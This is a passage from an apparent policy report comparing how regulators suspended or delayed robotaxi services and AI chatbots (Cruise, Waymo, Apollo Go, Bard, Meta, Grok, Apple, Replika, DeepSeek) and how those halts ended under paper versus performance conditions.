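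Cruise was less secretive with NHTSA, but its dealings with the agency did it more legal damage. The morning after the crash, its employees tried to show NHTSA a video that included the dragging, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing. They sent the agency a copy the same day. Yet the written report they filed that afternoon left out the dragging, and so did another report ten days after the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

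Cruise probably did not intend to hide the dragging completely, since it handed over the video. It may have left the dragging out of the paperwork deliberately or through very poor coordination. But Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, which makes an innocent explanation hard to sustain.

Cruise paid three penalties for what it had failed to tell regulators: $112,500 to the state for withholding information from the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and the $500,000 criminal fine. None of the penalties was for running over or dragging the pedestrian. In the criminal case, prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise set up a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually.

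The fines totaled about $2.1 million. When General Motors (GM), Cruise's owner, closed the taxi business, it expected to save more than $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day. The fines were therefore less than the cost of running Cruise for a day, and losing the permits was a far more serious sanction.

### Why GM closed Cruise's taxi business

According to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*, the suspension ended Cruise's driverless service in California and led to a purge of its leadership and layoffs of about a quarter of its staff, and GM cut back its spending on the company after the crash. Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless cars in other states two days after the California order.

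GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's taxi service. It blamed the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and did not cite the suspension. The accounts support that explanation, although GM also had reason to prefer it to admitting that its subsidiary had lost regulators' trust. Since GM bought control of Cruise in 2016, Cruise had lost more than $10 billion and brought in less than $500 million in revenue. Most of those losses must have come before October 2023, when Cruise still had its permits.

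GM might well have left the driverless taxi market even if the crash had never happened, since carmakers were already losing patience with the cost. In 2022, Ford closed Argo AI, the driverless car company it owned with Volkswagen, because it expected profits to be years away. No suspension forced that decision.

But the suspension also made it harder for Cruise to compete. Waymo kept its permits and opened its service to anyone in an 80-square-mile area of Los Angeles the month before GM's announcement. For more than 13 months, Cruise had to keep paying engineers without a driverless service in its home state, while Waymo, its main rival, gained customers. GM had once expected Cruise to earn $1 billion a year by 2025, but that target had become unrealistic.

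The suspension therefore probably determined when GM gave up, and the losses explain why it did not wait to get the permits back. The DMV had told Cruise what steps to take to apply for reinstatement, and a richer or more patient owner could have completed them.

No regulator decided whether Cruise's repaired cars were safe enough. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Closes Safety Investigation of Cruise Robotaxis* reported that NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025 without further action because Cruise had recalled its software and no longer operated on public roads. GM kept the technology for driver assistance in ordinary cars, where a person remains responsible for driving.

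### Apollo Go in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, got into trouble even though it had no crash like Cruise's. On the evening of 31 March 2026, its cloud system failed and about 100 cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes passengers trapped on main roads. One said that the car's emergency button kept disconnecting and that it took more than 20 calls to reach the company's hotline.

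Apollo Go's customer service confirmed the next day that it had stopped taking paid bookings citywide. By 3 August, passengers could book again in three districts, after about four months of what ifeng calls "rectification". The term suggests official supervision, but ifeng does not say whether the city ordered the halt or the company chose it.

The authorities also froze new robotaxi permits across China. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that they allowed new permits again in July. In the United States, rivals of Uber, Pony.ai and Cruise had faced no such freeze. Chinese officials seem to have treated the failure as a warning about any fleet that depends on a central system. The concern was reasonable, but the freeze also held back companies whose systems had not failed.

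San Francisco had a comparable failure the previous December, when a power cut knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and city dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, once waiting on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually demanded that Waymo's chief executive take the cars off the streets. The Assembly's paper mentions a software update afterwards but no action against Waymo's permits. The cases differ, since Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips and the trigger was outside the company's control, but the effect on passengers and on ambulance crews stuck behind stopped cars would have been much the same.

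### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides nationwide, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. It began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

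A DMV spokesman later said the department had imposed restrictions and corrective actions after the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The Assembly's paper, written three weeks after those incidents, does not list Waymo among the companies the DMV had acted against, so these restrictions may have been informal.

The repairs did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that footage of the encounter spread widely online.

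On 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits after finding that its driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public six days later. It bars Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, but Waymo can still test there with trained specialists at the wheel. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) and other news reports called the order a ban. It is closer to a partial suspension, because it ends once Waymo shows that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The order was still in force on 18 November, and the DMV had given no date for deciding whether to lift it.

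Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. The wider pause made sense because a car that cannot recognise a closed lane in Burlingame may well make the same mistake in Phoenix. It was also a commercial precaution, since another incursion in Texas or Florida would have made it harder to persuade California that the fault was under control.

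The November incidents injured nobody and caused no collisions, and Waymo called them "largely isolated". Waymo also says its cars crash much less often than human drivers do, but an average over millions of miles on many kinds of road can hide a specific weakness in construction zones, where people work on foot beside fast traffic. The DMV had also seen the same fault return after Waymo first tried to fix it, which is better evidence of a continuing hazard than any single incident.

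This order was the most precautionary of the California cases, since the DMV acted before anyone was hurt. It was also narrow, because Waymo could continue its rides on surface streets, which number more than half a million a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

### Narrow restrictions and honest operators

Apart from China's permit freeze, the authorities suspended only the company whose cars had failed, or only driving on the type of road where they had failed. That suits an industry in which each company develops its own driving software. Cruise's software misread a side impact, but that was little evidence that Waymo's would do the same, and stopping both companies would have deprived passengers of a service without a comparable gain in safety. The approach would work less well if several companies relied on the same faulty component.

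The power to limit part of a service may also lead regulators to act sooner. In August 2023, when the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, Cruise voluntarily cut its fleet after a collision with a fire truck and incidents in which its cars blocked emergency crews. In November 2026, when the DMV could restrict driving on a single type of road, it issued a binding order to Waymo after incursions that involved no collision. The DMV may have acted sooner because it had become more cautious after Cruise, or because Waymo's incidents were repeat failures. Still, taking cars off freeways is easier to justify than closing a taxi service, so a regulator that can impose the smaller limit has less reason to wait for an injury.

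The DMV did not accuse Waymo of hiding anything, as it had Cruise, and Waymo kept most of its service. Candour cannot explain the whole difference, since the Cruise crash badly injured someone and the 2023 rules did not allow a partial restriction. But the contrast matters for companies' incentives to report. If a company lost its entire permit after every serious incident, executives would have a strong reason to conceal the next one. They have more reason to be open if an honest report is likely to bring a limited restriction and a false one can end the service.

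## AI launches delayed in the European Union

Regulators in the European Union have delayed several AI products, mostly without issuing an order. They have no permits to take away, as California did with Cruise, because companies don't need one to launch a chatbot in the EU.

| What the company held back | Start | End | Length | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | June 2023 | 13 July 2023 | One month | GDPR |
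| Meta's training on public posts | 14 June 2024 | 27 May 2025 | Over 11 months | GDPR |
| X's use of certain posts to train Grok | 8 August 2024 | None | Permanent | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | September 2024 (planned release) | Spring 2025 | About half a year | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Announced 8 June 2026 | No date given | Open | Digital Markets Act |

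### How a delay works without an order

A company usually tells its lead authority before it launches an AI product in Europe. Under the one-stop-shop rule, the lead authority for Google, Meta and X is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The authority may then ask for the data protection impact assessment, which describes how a project could harm the people whose data it uses and how the company will reduce that risk. GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models* explains that the GDPR requires an assessment for any high-risk project. If the assessment is missing or unconvincing, the authority tells the company that it has concerns. This does not forbid the launch, but the company knows that going ahead could bring an investigation, a fine or an order to stop.

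The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023) sent Google a typical request on 15 June 2023. In the first of nine points, the ICO asked for copies of any impact assessments on Bard or PaLM 2, the language model behind Bard. The letter did not delay Bard's launch in Britain, where it was already available. In Ireland, the same question came before the launch and delayed it.

In practice, this procedure puts the burden of proof on the company, much as a permit regime would, but with fewer safeguards than either a permit regime or a formal suspension. When a company agrees to wait, it has no order to appeal, and the authority doesn't have to publish its reasons, put in writing what would end the delay, or show that the delay was proportionate.

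### Google's Bard

Google announced a "worldwide" launch of Bard in May 2023 that left out the EU, according to Neowin. It then planned an EU launch for the week of 13 June, less than seven weeks after ChatGPT had returned to Italy. Graham Doyle, deputy commissioner of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), said Google had informed the authority only recently. Silicon Republic reported that the DPC had received no detailed briefing and seen no impact assessment or other supporting documents. Engadget's *Google forced to delay Bard AI's EU launch over privacy concerns* reports that the DPC gave no date for finishing its examination.

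Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July. By then, it had given people more information about how it used their data and let them opt out of some uses, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). OpenAI had made similar changes while ChatGPT was suspended in Italy, and that suspension lasted about as long as Bard's delay. Unlike the suspension, the delay didn't take away a service that people in the EU were already using.

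The DPC let Bard launch but later opened a formal inquiry into whether PaLM 2 complied with the GDPR. By then, Google had largely replaced the model with Gemini. Informal delay can improve notices and controls within weeks, but it postpones the harder questions about training data.

### Meta's training pause

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users across Europe. The change was due to take effect on 26 June. Before then, the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries. According to Global Relay, Meta's new privacy policy would have let it use private images and tracking data going back to 2007, much more than the public posts the DPC describes. Both accounts may be right, since companies often write privacy policies that permit more than they plan to do.

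Meta met the DPC on 13 June and postponed the training. It also put off launching its AI applications in Europe, according to *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), a press release from Hamburg's data protection authority.

Meta decided to pause its plans to train generative AI after the Irish and British regulators asked it to, but the parties described the decision differently. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the Irish regulator welcomed a decision "by Meta". Meta said it was "disappointed" by the Irish regulator's request for a delay, according to Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash* (2024). The British regulator acknowledged its own request in the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024), which thanks Meta for responding to "our request to pause and review" the plans.

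The pause lasted so long partly because the regulators had not agreed on what the law required. On 4 September, almost three months into the pause, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion. It asked to what extent each stage of training and running a model involves processing personal data, and how to assess a company's legal basis for that processing.

The board answered in December with Opinion 28/2024, which sets out general criteria for authorities to use when they assess the development and deployment of AI models. The board did not approve Meta's plan, so Meta had to revise its proposal and the DPC and the other authorities had to review it. The revision and review took about five more months.

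Meta planned to begin training on 27 May 2025, 11 months after the original date. Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what had changed:

- Meta notified all users, gave them more time to respond and explained how to make old posts private.
- The objection form was easier to use, worked inside the apps and had been available for over a year.
- Meta removed identifying details from the data, filtered the data sets and filtered the model's output.
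- It updated its impact assessment and its analysis of why its legitimate interest justified the training.

The DPC also required a report on how well the safeguards worked, due in October 2025.

After the pause, Meta still trained on adults' public posts unless they objected, as it had originally proposed. Users could already object in June 2024, when Hamburg's data protection commissioner was urging them to do so before the deadline. The pause gave people a much better chance to refuse, but the Cross-Border Data Forum overstated the change when it concluded that the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal.

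### X and the High Court

X did not wait and began processing Europeans' public posts to train Grok on 7 May 2024. On 8 August, the DPC asked the Irish High Court to intervene under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018. This section lets the DPC ask the court to order a company to suspend, restrict or stop processing personal data if the DPC sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) says no lead authority had taken such action before.

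The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, accepted that the matter was urgent. X seemed to agree that users needed stronger protections, but it had introduced them only months after the processing began, and not for everyone at once. The Data Protection Commission (2024) quotes the judge as saying that the data was being used to train "the Grok 1 I think it is", which shows how little a court may know about a model at this stage.

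The court never had to make the order, because X undertook the same day to suspend its use of the posts. On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent, which ended the case. An undertaking to a court has more legal force than a promise to a regulator, because a company that breaks it can be in contempt of court. But this one covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, about 12 weeks. Neither of the DPC's statements mentions deleting or retraining any model already trained on the posts, and the court did not decide whether X had broken the law.

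The case probably made informal requests more effective, because companies now know that the DPC is willing to go to court and can get a result within a day.

### Why regulators could stop training

The DPC could stop training in these two rare cases because training on personal data is itself a use of that data. It did not have to wait for a finished product or show that the model was dangerous.

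An authority can stop AI training before it starts only if it knows about the plan. The DPC knew of Meta's plan because Meta disclosed it and then notified millions of users, so the DPC could intervene before training began. X had already been processing posts for three months when the DPC went to court, so the DPC could only limit further processing.

### Apple and competition law

Apple blamed its delays on a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA, a competition law for the largest online platforms, requires Apple to give other companies' products access to the same iPhone functions that its own products use. In June 2024, Apple said it would not bring Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for writing, images and summaries, to the EU that autumn. It also held back two screen-sharing features, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union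 at Launch* (2024).

Apple's safety argument was about the law rather than its AI. DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* quotes the company's warning that it might have to weaken its products in ways that "risk user privacy and data security". *Some European users will get access to Apple Intelligence after all* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Apple said that August it would offer Apple Intelligence to European Mac users. The Commission's list of Apple platforms covered by the DMA includes the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's. Apple was evidently willing to offer the AI features to Europeans when it did not have to open them to rivals.

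The same dispute arose again in 2026 over Siri AI, a new version of Apple's assistant. Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it would release the assistant in the EU on Macs and its Vision headsets but not on iPhones, iPads or watches. It objected that it would have to let any rival assistant read messages, make purchases and operate other apps, and noted that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal personal data. Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to give rival assistants access to these functions. It offered to phase this in over 18 months if Siri AI could be available in the meantime.

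The Commission described this offer as a request for an exemption. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says rivals would need the user's consent for access, and that Apple made no concrete proposal that complied with the law. It also argues that 18 months without equal access could entrench Apple's position in a new market.

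These accounts can be reconciled. Apple wanted to release its own assistant before rivals had full access, and the Commission wanted rivals to have it at launch. The DMA does not forbid Siri AI, but releasing it without giving rivals that access would risk a fine of up to 10 percent of Apple's worldwide turnover. Apple's security concern is real, though the DMA already allows protective measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

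Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* that Siri AI remained blocked afterwards. In mid-August, Lefebvre (2026) reported in *Siri AI en Europe* that the two sides were still giving opposite explanations.

### Counting the delays

The best count of delayed models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

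The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. The 68 seem to include both markets, since 11 percent of 375 is only about 41. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) attributes the whole 11 percent to data protection rules, which goes further than the study.

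Most of these delays did not keep Europeans from the best model available. The main exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which reached the EU as a web app 71 days late while it ranked first on an index of model capabilities. European developers could still build applications with it from the day of its American release. Delays also became less common, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. They did limit some models to selected organisations, and the researchers suggest that US national security concerns may now restrict European access more than regulation does.

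But a count of language models leaves out many of the products that people notice. In spring 2025, TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported that Meta had released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. It also reported that Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram had arrived 18 months after their American launch, and that Google's AI Overviews, which answer questions above the search results, had come nine months late and to only eight member states. Markeviciute (2026) wrote in June that a growing number of companies were delaying or withholding features. These reports are compatible with GovAI's finding, because a company can release a model on time while keeping a phone or search feature that uses it out of Europe.

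Some Europeans get around the delays by using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Fortune (2025) reports that when OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in the EU and the UK, guides to reaching it through a VPN spread online. This workaround is practical for individuals, but a business could hardly build a product on it.

### The dispute over causes

Regulators say they asked only for ordinary compliance, while companies say the rules are unclear. Many European policymakers suspect that companies delay products to make a political point, according to CEPA, a think tank. The evidence supports the regulators in some cases and the companies in others.

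In the Bard case, the regulator has the better argument. The GDPR's requirement for impact assessments had been in force for five years, and the DPC had seen nothing from Google by the week of the planned launch. Google solved the problem in a month, which suggests that uncertainty about the law was not the main obstacle.

Meta had more reason to complain about unclear rules. It gave the DPC three months' notice, and the regulator itself said it needed "clarity" from the European board. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) blames the way authorities apply the GDPR rather than the regulation itself. Its main evidence is that Britain has broadly the same law but quickly decided that Meta could train its models. GovAI's figures are consistent with this, and its researchers attribute the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification.

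However, legal uncertainty does not fully explain why Meta postponed its chatbot's EU launch in June 2024 along with its training on Europeans' posts. Its chatbots were already available in the EU by the time Llama 4 came out in April 2025, before that training began. Meta could therefore offer a chatbot in Europe without the data, so postponing the launch was at least partly a choice.

The suspicion that a delay is meant as political pressure is strongest in Apple's case. *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the unusually sharp wording of Apple's press release and its early effort to blame Brussels. Apple is campaigning against the rule it cites for the delay, and customers who miss the feature may join in. But withholding a heavily advertised feature from every iPhone in the EU gives people there less reason to buy a new one. Apple may sincerely object to the rule and also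 welcome the pressure on the Commission.

Companies' explanations for delayed launches are unreliable. In 2024, Apple blamed the DMA, Meta the GDPR and OpenAI the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). Yet GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. The Act's rules for general-purpose models did not take effect until August 2025, so they did not yet bind OpenAI, though it may have been preparing for them. GovAI's attribution of causes has the same problem, because it relies on public sources and companies have an interest in what appears in them. GovAI's researchers also warned that enforcement of the AI Act could create new barriers, Figueiredo (2026) reported.

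Consumer and privacy groups argue that a delay is not necessarily a loss. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, and noyb told TechRepublic that developers should make products that protect people's safety and privacy. Meta's pause partly supports their argument, because it led to better notices and filters before training began. The argument is weaker for Apple Intelligence, because Europeans waited about half a year for it over a dispute about rivals' access to the iPhone, and the delay was not meant to make the AI safer.

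## How temporary suspensions end

A launch delay ends when the company releases the product. A suspension is harder to end because someone has to decide whether the company has done enough. In most of the chatbot cases, regulators based that decision on what the company told them. The agencies that license driverless cars have asked for more than the company's own account, and their suspensions have lasted longer.

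### Six kinds of ending

| Ending | Cases | Who decided, and on what evidence | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service restored on conditions | ChatGPT and Replika in Italy; Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | The regulator, mostly from the company's letters and promises | The Garante tested Replika in 2025; Indonesia promised to keep supervising Grok |
| Partial return under limits | Pony.ai; Apollo Go | The California DMV, after Pony.ai repaired its software; unclear for Apollo Go | The DMV later acted against Pony.ai again |
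| Exit of the company | Cruise; Uber in Arizona | The company or its owner, without any ruling on safety | None |
| Permanent exclusion | DeepSeek in Italy; X's use of certain posts to train Grok | The Garante, after DeepSeek denied that EU law applied; X itself, in an undertaking to a court | The Garante opened an investigation; X risks contempt of court |
| Repeal or silent lapse | New Orleans's police ban; arguably IBM's withdrawal | The city council; IBM, by its own reading of its promise | Reporters and campaigners |
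| Annulment in court | OpenAI's fine, but no suspension so far | A judge, on which authority could decide the case | None |

Courts have played little part in ending suspensions because they are too slow. The Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine almost three years after ChatGPT had returned to Italy, too late to affect the suspension. The Garante then took its decision off its website, describing the removal as temporary. The Cross-Border Data Forum noted that in the same week a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon over targeted advertising, because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

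### Replika

Replika is a companion chatbot made by Luka, a San Francisco company. Users can set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, the Garante's president used the same urgent procedure to stop Luka from processing the data of people in Italy. Luka said the service was only for adults, but its sign-up page asked for a name, email address and gender, but not an age. Replika did not block users who said they were children and kept giving them unsuitable answers.

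Luka cut off Italian users promptly and asked the Garante twice that spring to lift the order. In June it also offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. On 22 June, 20 weeks after the block, the Garante agreed to suspend the order on six conditions, which it lists in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), its later decision on the case:

- an updated privacy policy that users see before they register;
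- an age gate on every registration page;
- a "cooling-off period", so that a child whom the age gate turns away cannot simply enter a different date of birth;
- an easy way to object to the use of personal data, or to see, correct or delete it;
- a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with software that analyses users' language;
- a plan for letting users report inappropriate answers.

Luka reported on 14 July that it had met all six conditions and would apply the measures in Italy when the service returned. By then, the block had lasted more than five months. None of the conditions required Luka to show that the chatbot's answers had changed, although those answers were one of the reasons for the block.

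The Garante's technical staff later found that the age checks were easy to bypass. A child could avoid the 24-hour cooling-off period by opening a private browser window and using another email address. Users could also change their date of birth after signing up, so a child who had lied to get in could enter their real age and keep using the service. The language analysis prompted users to confirm their age only if they stated outright that they were under 18.

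In May 2025 the Garante announced a €5 million fine and a new investigation into how Luka trained its model, according to its press release *AI* (2025). It gave Luka 30 days to fix the age checks and the privacy policy, which was still only in English, rather than blocking Replika again. This was less restrictive, but it left children exposed in the meantime to a weakness the Garante already knew about.

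Luka's appeal against the decision was pending when the Garante announced the fine. The OpenAI judgment may help Luka. Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, and if a court accepted that, the Dutch regulator would arguably have been the lead authority.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and millions of people downloaded its chatbot within days. On 28 January the Garante asked how the company used their data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and blocked the service on 30 January.

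The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), imposes a "definitive" limit on the use of Italians' data, but does so urgently and "pending the completion of the necessary investigation". It sets no conditions for lifting the limit, so it is closer to a ban than a suspension. Yet DeepSeek could have fixed most of the violations the Garante listed through paperwork, such as appointing an EU representative and explaining its legal basis for each use of data. Its storage of Italians' data in China would have been harder to fix. The Garante could still have turned the list into conditions, as it did for OpenAI, but OpenAI had asked for a meeting within four days of the order against it, whereas DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it.

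DeepSeek obeyed the order only in part. Its app stayed out of the Italian app stores, but people who already had it could keep using it and the website still worked, according to Longo in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. Under Italian law, anyone who defies such an order can face prison, but this is hard to enforce because DeepSeek has no offices outside China.

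DeepSeek's website was still open to Italians at the end of the year. On 10 December, more than ten months after the Garante's order, officials from Italy's competition authority recorded how the chatbot answered "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") (AGCM, 2025). The authority had opened a case in April because DeepSeek gave users too little warning about hallucinations (false or invented answers). On 16 December it accepted DeepSeek's commitments, which included permanent warnings in Italian and a full Italian translation of its terms, displayed automatically to users with Italian internet addresses. This was the first time DeepSeek had adapted its site to a particular country, which is difficult to reconcile with its claim that it had not entered the Italian market.

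The Cross-Border Data Forum described the Garante's ban as continuing in March 2026. Its judgment that DeepSeek was "effectively excluded" from Italy is too strong, because Italians could use the website and reach DeepSeek's models through other companies' products, such as the paid version of Nova AI, a Turkish app that combines several chatbots. The ban did make DeepSeek harder to find on a phone, which probably matters most to people who had not yet tried it.

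Other authorities followed Italy more cautiously. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) lists investigations in a dozen other EU countries. *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's tools, and third-party applications built on its technology, from government hardware. The American order covers far fewer people than Italy's but is easier to enforce, because the government controls its own computers.

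### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block X's chatbot Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later. Berry's *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026) reported that people had been using Grok to make sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent. The Malaysian regulator also appointed lawyers to begin legal proceedings but gave no details, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

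Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, 22 days after blocking it. Indonesia relied on X's "written commitment containing concrete steps for service improvement and prevention of misuse", and Malaysia accepted similar assurances, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). Alexander Sabar, a senior official at Indonesia's communications ministry, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", as quoted by APSN (2026). He said the ministry would keep verifying X's safeguards and could suspend Grok again if it found violations.

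Indonesia therefore let the service return before doing much of the checking. This order is defensible because the block also cut off users who had never made such an image. But a regulator has less influence over a company once the service is back, as the Garante learned from OpenAI's failed information campaign. The threat of a second block restores some of that influence if the ministry looks for violations.

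xAI, the company that develops Grok, made a more specific promise to the Philippines. It said it would modify Grok for the local market with the "total exclusion of pornographic content, particularly child sexual abuse material", according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. A regulator could catch xAI breaking that promise with a single image, which is harder to do with a promise of "service improvement".

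### Paper conditions and performance conditions

A company can meet a paper condition by producing a document, a form or a promise, but to meet a performance condition it has to show that the system now behaves differently. Some conditions fall in between. Luka's cooling-off period, for example, was an actual software feature, but the Garante let the service return based on the company's statement that the feature existed, before anyone had established that it kept children out.

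| Case | Length of halt | Condition for return | Kind of condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, Malaysia | Nearly two weeks | Promised safeguards | Paper | Restored in January 2026 |
| Grok, Indonesia | 22 days | Written commitment | Paper | Restored on 1 February 2026, under supervision |
| ChatGPT, Italy | About four weeks | Notices, objection forms, age gate | Mostly paper | Restored in April 2023 |
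| Replika, Italy | Over five months | Privacy policy, age gate, cooling-off period, plans | Mostly paper | Conditional return; age checks still defective in April 2025 |
| Meta's AI training, EU | Over 11 months | Better notices and objection form, data filters | Mixed | Resumed in May 2025 |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan | About four months | "Rectification" | Unclear | Bookings in three districts from August 2026 |
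| Pony.ai, California | Permit back by the end of 2022, after a crash in October 2021 | Software repair, then a safety driver | Performance | Partial return; later left California |
| Cruise, California | Over 13 months | Proof that it had corrected its deficiencies | Performance | Owner closed the taxi service |
| Waymo, California freeways | Since 11 November 2026 | Proof of effective correction | Performance | In force on 18 November 2026 |
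| DeepSeek, Italy | Since 30 January 2025 | None | None | In force in March 2026; website open in December 2025 |
| Amazon's police moratorium | Since June 2020 | None, after an initial one-year limit | None | In force, on narrower terms |
| Microsoft's police halt | Since June 2020 | Strong regulation | Outside the company's control | In force |

Companies meet paper conditions quickly once they know what the conditions are. OpenAI reported compliance 17 days after the Garante set out its demands, and Luka took 22 days. Replika's block lasted much longer than ChatGPT's mainly because Luka waited 20 weeks for the Garante's demands, while OpenAI waited 12 days. Meta's pause was also long because regulators needed months to agree on what the law required.

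Performance conditions have taken longer to meet. Cruise had not met its conditions after 13 months, when General Motors gave up on the taxi service. Part of the difference is that a faulty car can kill someone, so regulators are slower to let it back on the road. The sample is also small. But there is still reason to expect longer halts from performance conditions, because a company can write a privacy notice in a week, whereas to fix a fault it has to find the cause, repair it and collect evidence that the repair works.

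Publishing a document is the right remedy when the violation is a missing document, but a poor one when the complaint is about what the system does. OpenAI had failed to tell people how it used their data, and a notice largely corrected that, whereas the complaint about Grok concerned the images it produced. DeepSeek's agreement with the competition authority includes both disclosures and changes to the system. The warnings and translated terms are easy to check, but DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations through better training data and further training. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) points out that the company has to file a report confirming that it has taken these measures, but does not have to show a measurable fall in errors. In The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe*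 (2026), Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI called the interface changes "relatively easy to implement" and the technical improvements "harder to guarantee".

Regulators could set performance conditions for chatbots too. Before lifting the block on Grok, for example, officials could have tried 300 randomly chosen prompts asking for sexualised images of real people. If all of them failed, officials could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such prompts would succeed. Even a rate just below that could mean thousands of images on a large social network, and determined users would look for wording the officials had not tried. The test would still have given officials better evidence than a letter from the company, and it would have taken perhaps a few days.

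### Repeat suspensions

A second halt for the same fault suggests that the condition for lifting the first was too weak. The clearest case is Waymo, whose cars drove into another closure in November 2026, after the corrective actions that followed its construction-zone incidents in May. Those actions evidently had not established that the cars could recognise a closed lane.

Pony.ai's second setback is weaker evidence because it concerned the company's test drivers, not the software fault behind the first. The condition for the first return may have been adequate for the software but unrelated to how Pony.ai supervised its staff.

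The lack of a second suspension proves little unless someone has checked the system. The Garante never blocked Replika again, but its tests showed that the age checks were failing. Those findings came almost 21 months after Luka had reported compliance, and the Garante was still checking only because its investigation remained open. If it had closed the case when it agreed to let Replika return, the case would have looked like evidence that conditions checked only on paper can work.

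### Halts without an attainable condition

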